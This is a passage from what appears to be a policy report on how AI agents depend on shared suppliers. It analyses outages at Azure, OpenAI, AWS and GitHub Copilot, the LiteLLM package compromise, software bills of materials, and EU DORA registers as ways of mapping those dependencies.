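| Model provider | Its direct customers, their traffic and its own suppliers | Which agents a customer's traffic serves, and whether they have a backup |
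| Tool service | Its customers and its own suppliers | Its customers' other suppliers |
| Business that deploys an agent | Its contracts and the requests its agent sends | The suppliers of its tools |
| Website that agents use as a data source | Visits to its pages | Which visits come from which agent |

Website operators have trouble counting agents because so few identify themselves reliably. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 products publish stable technical identifiers that a website can check, while six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. The operator of a website that supplies prices to thousands of agents may therefore not know that the site is a shared dependency.

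A regulator could combine these partial views. If a model provider disclosed that a tool service is its customer, and the tool service disclosed that a retailer is its customer, the regulator could trace a chain from the retailer to the provider. Everyone would have to identify companies in the same way, and businesses would have to hand over customer lists that they normally keep confidential.

### Market shares from interested parties

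Each provider knows how much traffic it handles, but well-known estimates of market share come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Menlo Ventures, which has published estimates of what businesses spend on each provider's models, is an investor in Anthropic. OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models, has published traffic data, but only for its own customers. The US Census Bureau has no such conflict of interest, but its regular business survey measures how many firms use AI, not which provider they use.

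Incident reports occasionally help outsiders estimate how much a service depends on one model. On July 29, 2026, a fault at an outside provider caused errors in Anthropic's Fable 5 model on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that offers several companies' models. At the peak, 21% of requests to Fable 5 failed. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) reports an average failure rate of 0.006% across all Copilot requests. If all those failures involved Fable 5, the model handled at least 0.03% of requests (0.006% divided by 21%). The true share is higher because the model's average failure rate was below its peak. If GitHub had also published that average, anyone could have calculated the share.

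Copilot as a whole lost almost no requests during this incident, but an agent restricted to Fable 5 could have lost a fifth of its requests at the peak. Other models remained available, so the damage to each user depended on how easily they could switch to one.

### A network fault behind an OpenAI outage

On July 23, 2026, some users of ChatGPT and of OpenAI's service for developers got errors for nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) blamed an infrastructure provider whose maintenance system had removed network routes from more equipment than intended.

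OpenAI did not name the provider, but it was probably Microsoft. *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) describes the same kind of maintenance error in Azure's West US region. That outage began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, the same minute as OpenAI's. Microsoft finished undoing the error at 11:26 a.m., about when OpenAI's provider restored its network.

Barua, the founder of IncidentHub, which sells outage monitoring, counted 19 services that acknowledged problems related to the Azure outage. One was MongoDB Cloud, which had trouble with databases hosted in the region. A refund agent that used an OpenAI model and kept its order history in one of those databases could have lost both at once, even if the retailer had no contract with Microsoft. Barua notes that the true number of affected services is probably higher because some don't name their suppliers. OpenAI's report shows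 that such a count could easily miss a large service.

The effects also outlasted the original fault. Microsoft declared all its services recovered at 12:41 p.m., but OpenAI's did not fully recover until 2:26 p.m. Of the 19 services that Barua counted, 16 still listed the incident as open after Azure's recovery, although some may have been slow to update their status pages. In OpenAI's case, the provider's automatic defenses against floods of traffic had switched on in additional regions and blocked traffic there. A map of which services used the West US region would not have been enough to predict the blocking in other regions.

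Even for this well-documented outage, an outsider can't calculate the average loss, because OpenAI reported only that "some users" had errors.

### Outages that overlap by chance

Two days later, OpenAI's services failed twice more. This time OpenAI (2026) blamed its own configuration update, which had prevented an internal service from retrieving user data. Engineers reversed the update, but an automatic system applied it again. GitHub had outages the same morning:

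| Service | First period (UTC) | Second period (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's services | 8:59–9:50 | 11:24–11:58 |
| GitHub Actions, which runs automated tasks | 8:45–9:13 | 12:08–12:48 |
| GPT models in GitHub Copilot | 9:42–10:11 (times of GitHub's notices) | |

The trouble at GitHub Actions began 14 minutes before OpenAI's, and GitHub attributed it to maintenance and capacity changes in one of its data stores. Nothing in either company's account suggests a common cause, but someone who knew only the times might conclude that GitHub Actions relies on OpenAI.

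The failures in Copilot, however, almost certainly did come from OpenAI. GitHub blamed problems with seven GPT models on an "upstream model provider", according to Pingoru (2026), which collects status notices. GitHub posted its first notice 43 minutes after OpenAI's outage began, a longer gap than in the coincidental case.

Such coincidences are common. The eight incidents in GitHub's report for July lasted about 30 hours, or 4% of the month. If 20 unrelated services each had problems 4% of the time, at least one would be having problems 56% of the time. An estimator who compared every outage with the status pages of 20 services would find an unrelated match more often than not.

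The operators' explanations are more informative than the times, but they are inconsistent. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) named OpenAI as the provider that had delayed Copilot's recovery from an outage by about half an hour, but the July notices named no provider. GitHub also left both the GPT and the Fable 5 incidents out of its monthly report for July.

### How a database fault in Virginia reached other regions

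An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 shows how many links there can be within one supplier. It began late on October 19 in AWS's Northern Virginia region and lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how the fault spread:

1. Two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other and erased the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service. Nothing could open new connections to it for almost three hours.
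2. The system that starts new virtual machines relies on DynamoDB. By the time the database recovered, so much work had piled up that tasks expired before the system could finish them. It stayed stuck until engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of it.
3. A backlog then delayed the network settings of new machines. Automatic health checks mistook this for a fault and took working equipment out of service.
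4. Amazon Connect, which businesses use to run call centers, had mostly recovered, but it began to fail again more than four hours after the database came back.

Virtual machines that were already running kept working throughout. An agent on one of them could have continued if it needed none of the affected services, while an identical agent that had to start a new machine could not have. A table of suppliers would have shown the same entry for AWS for both agents.

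Even customers with nothing in Virginia had problems. For about an hour and a half, some customers in every AWS region could not run queries on Redshift, a service for analyzing data, because Redshift looked up user groups in Virginia. AWS called this a defect, so it probably didn't know about the dependency, and asking AWS beforehand might not have revealed it.

AWS's customer support system switched to a backup region as planned, but it still locked out legitimate users because a component returned invalid information about accounts. The system could have bypassed that component if the component had returned an error instead.

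The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reported that the messaging service Signal stopped working and that Slack and Zoom had problems. A business that used Slack to approve its agents' actions might have had to stop the agents even if it was not an AWS customer. Neither AWS nor The Pragmatic Engineer reported how many AI agents failed.

### The LiteLLM attack

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the program mentioned earlier for switching between model providers. The versions contained code that stole passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced the likely source to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used on their software. Businesses that used LiteLLM were therefore exposed to Trivy, even though it was not part of the program they installed.

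LiteLLM also reached people who had not chosen to install it. FutureSearch, which published an early warning about the attack, had an old agent tool server that it had mostly stopped using. Loading this server in a code editor also installed the newest version of LiteLLM, because the server's software did not specify a version.

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 software packages that rely directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them accepted at least one of the malicious versions. But PyPI, the public library that distributes LiteLLM and most other Python software, estimated in its *Incident Report* (2026) that only 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically.

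Both figures can be right. FutureSearch gave every package equal weight, however many people installed it, and many users keep a file that fixes the exact versions to install. The 88% therefore overstates the share of installations at risk. The count of 2,337 understates how many packages were at risk, because FutureSearch did not trace packages that rely on LiteLLM through another package.

Accounts of the attack differ even on basic facts:

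| Source | Time available | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

PyPI runs the library and removed the files, so its figures are probably the most reliable. But downloads don't measure how many agents were affected, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day, and the malicious code in one of the two versions ran only if the user started a particular part of LiteLLM. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made package were safe because it specified fixed versions.

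The attack could also spread through stolen keys, which no list of suppliers would show. According to PyPI, attackers use these keys to publish malicious versions of other packages, which then steal more keys. To calculate the branching ratio, an estimator would have to know which developers' machines hold keys to which packages. PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing new versions. A three-day wait would have stopped this attack, since PyPI removed the files in less than three hours.

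### Lists of components

After the LiteLLM attack, a business first had to find out whether any of its software contained LiteLLM. It could have done so in minutes with a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, if the list also included the components of those components. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require a software bill of materials for many products from December 2027, but only the top level of components is mandatory. A top-level list would miss LiteLLM wherever another package had brought it in. Manufacturers also don't have to publish the lists.

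Even a complete bill of materials leaves out relevant information. It describes one version of a program, but a program that always fetches the latest components may contain different ones the next day. Trivy would not normally appear in LiteLLM's list because LiteLLM's developers used it only to check their code. A bill of materials also doesn't show how heavily an agent relies on each component. Producing one takes fairly little effort because software can automate most of it, but an attacker who obtains a detailed list could use it to find products with a known flaw.

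Some bill-of-materials formats can also record AI models and their training data. An AI bill of materials for an agent can list most of its direct dependencies, including the models it calls. It reveals less about the dependencies of a model that another company runs. The agent's developer can name the model, but only the provider knows which data centers run it, and the provider can change them without notice.

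### Registers in finance

Financial firms in the EU already have to report much of this information. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for digital services and make it available to regulators. If a service supports a critical function, the register must also include the subcontractors whose failure would disrupt it, along with their place in the supply chain. The register gives regulators a list of a firm's direct dependencies and, for these services, part of the upstream set.

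The registers also contain rough information about weights and backups. For critical functions, firms grade how heavily they rely on a service and how easily they could replace its supplier. These grades are too coarse to show whether an agent would lose 40% or 60% of its function in an outage, a difference that could determine whether it fails.

Keeping the registers is a lot of work. In a voluntary trial in 2024, only 6.5% of registers passed all 116 data quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. The registers are also sensitive, because a combined version would show an attacker which supplier to target. Regulators keep them confidential, so outside researchers can't use them to estimate risk.

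Regulators can combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms share. In November 2025, the EU's financial regulators published their first list of critical providers. The 19 companies included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Financial firms may still have used those two companies' models often, because a bank that used GPT through Azure would have recorded its contract with Microsoft.

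The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, published a report in October 2025 on how authorities could monitor AI in finance. Its suggested indicators include how concentrated the suppliers are and how easily firms could replace them. These would mostly provide totals for the whole system. Most authorities were still at an early stage of this monitoring, and inconsistent definitions made their data hard to compare. The indicators cover AI in general, so authorities would have to ask about agents separately.

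DORA doesn't treat AI agents as a separate category either. If a bank buys an agent as a service, the contract belongs in the register, but the entry may not identify it as an agent. If the bank builds its own agent, the register lists only the services it buys for it. DORA doesn't cover the online retailer with the refund agent.

Even so, the registers could give regulators a way to find agents to sample, at least within finance. A regulator could draw contracts at random, ask which of them support an agent, and trace those agents' upstream sets in full. If one contract in ten involved an agent, finding 400 agents would take about 4,000 inquiries, most of them needing only one question. Agents with many contracts would be more likely to appear in the sample, so the regulator would have to weight them less. Because firms already have to make their registers available, the regulator could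 also see which firms failed to answer.
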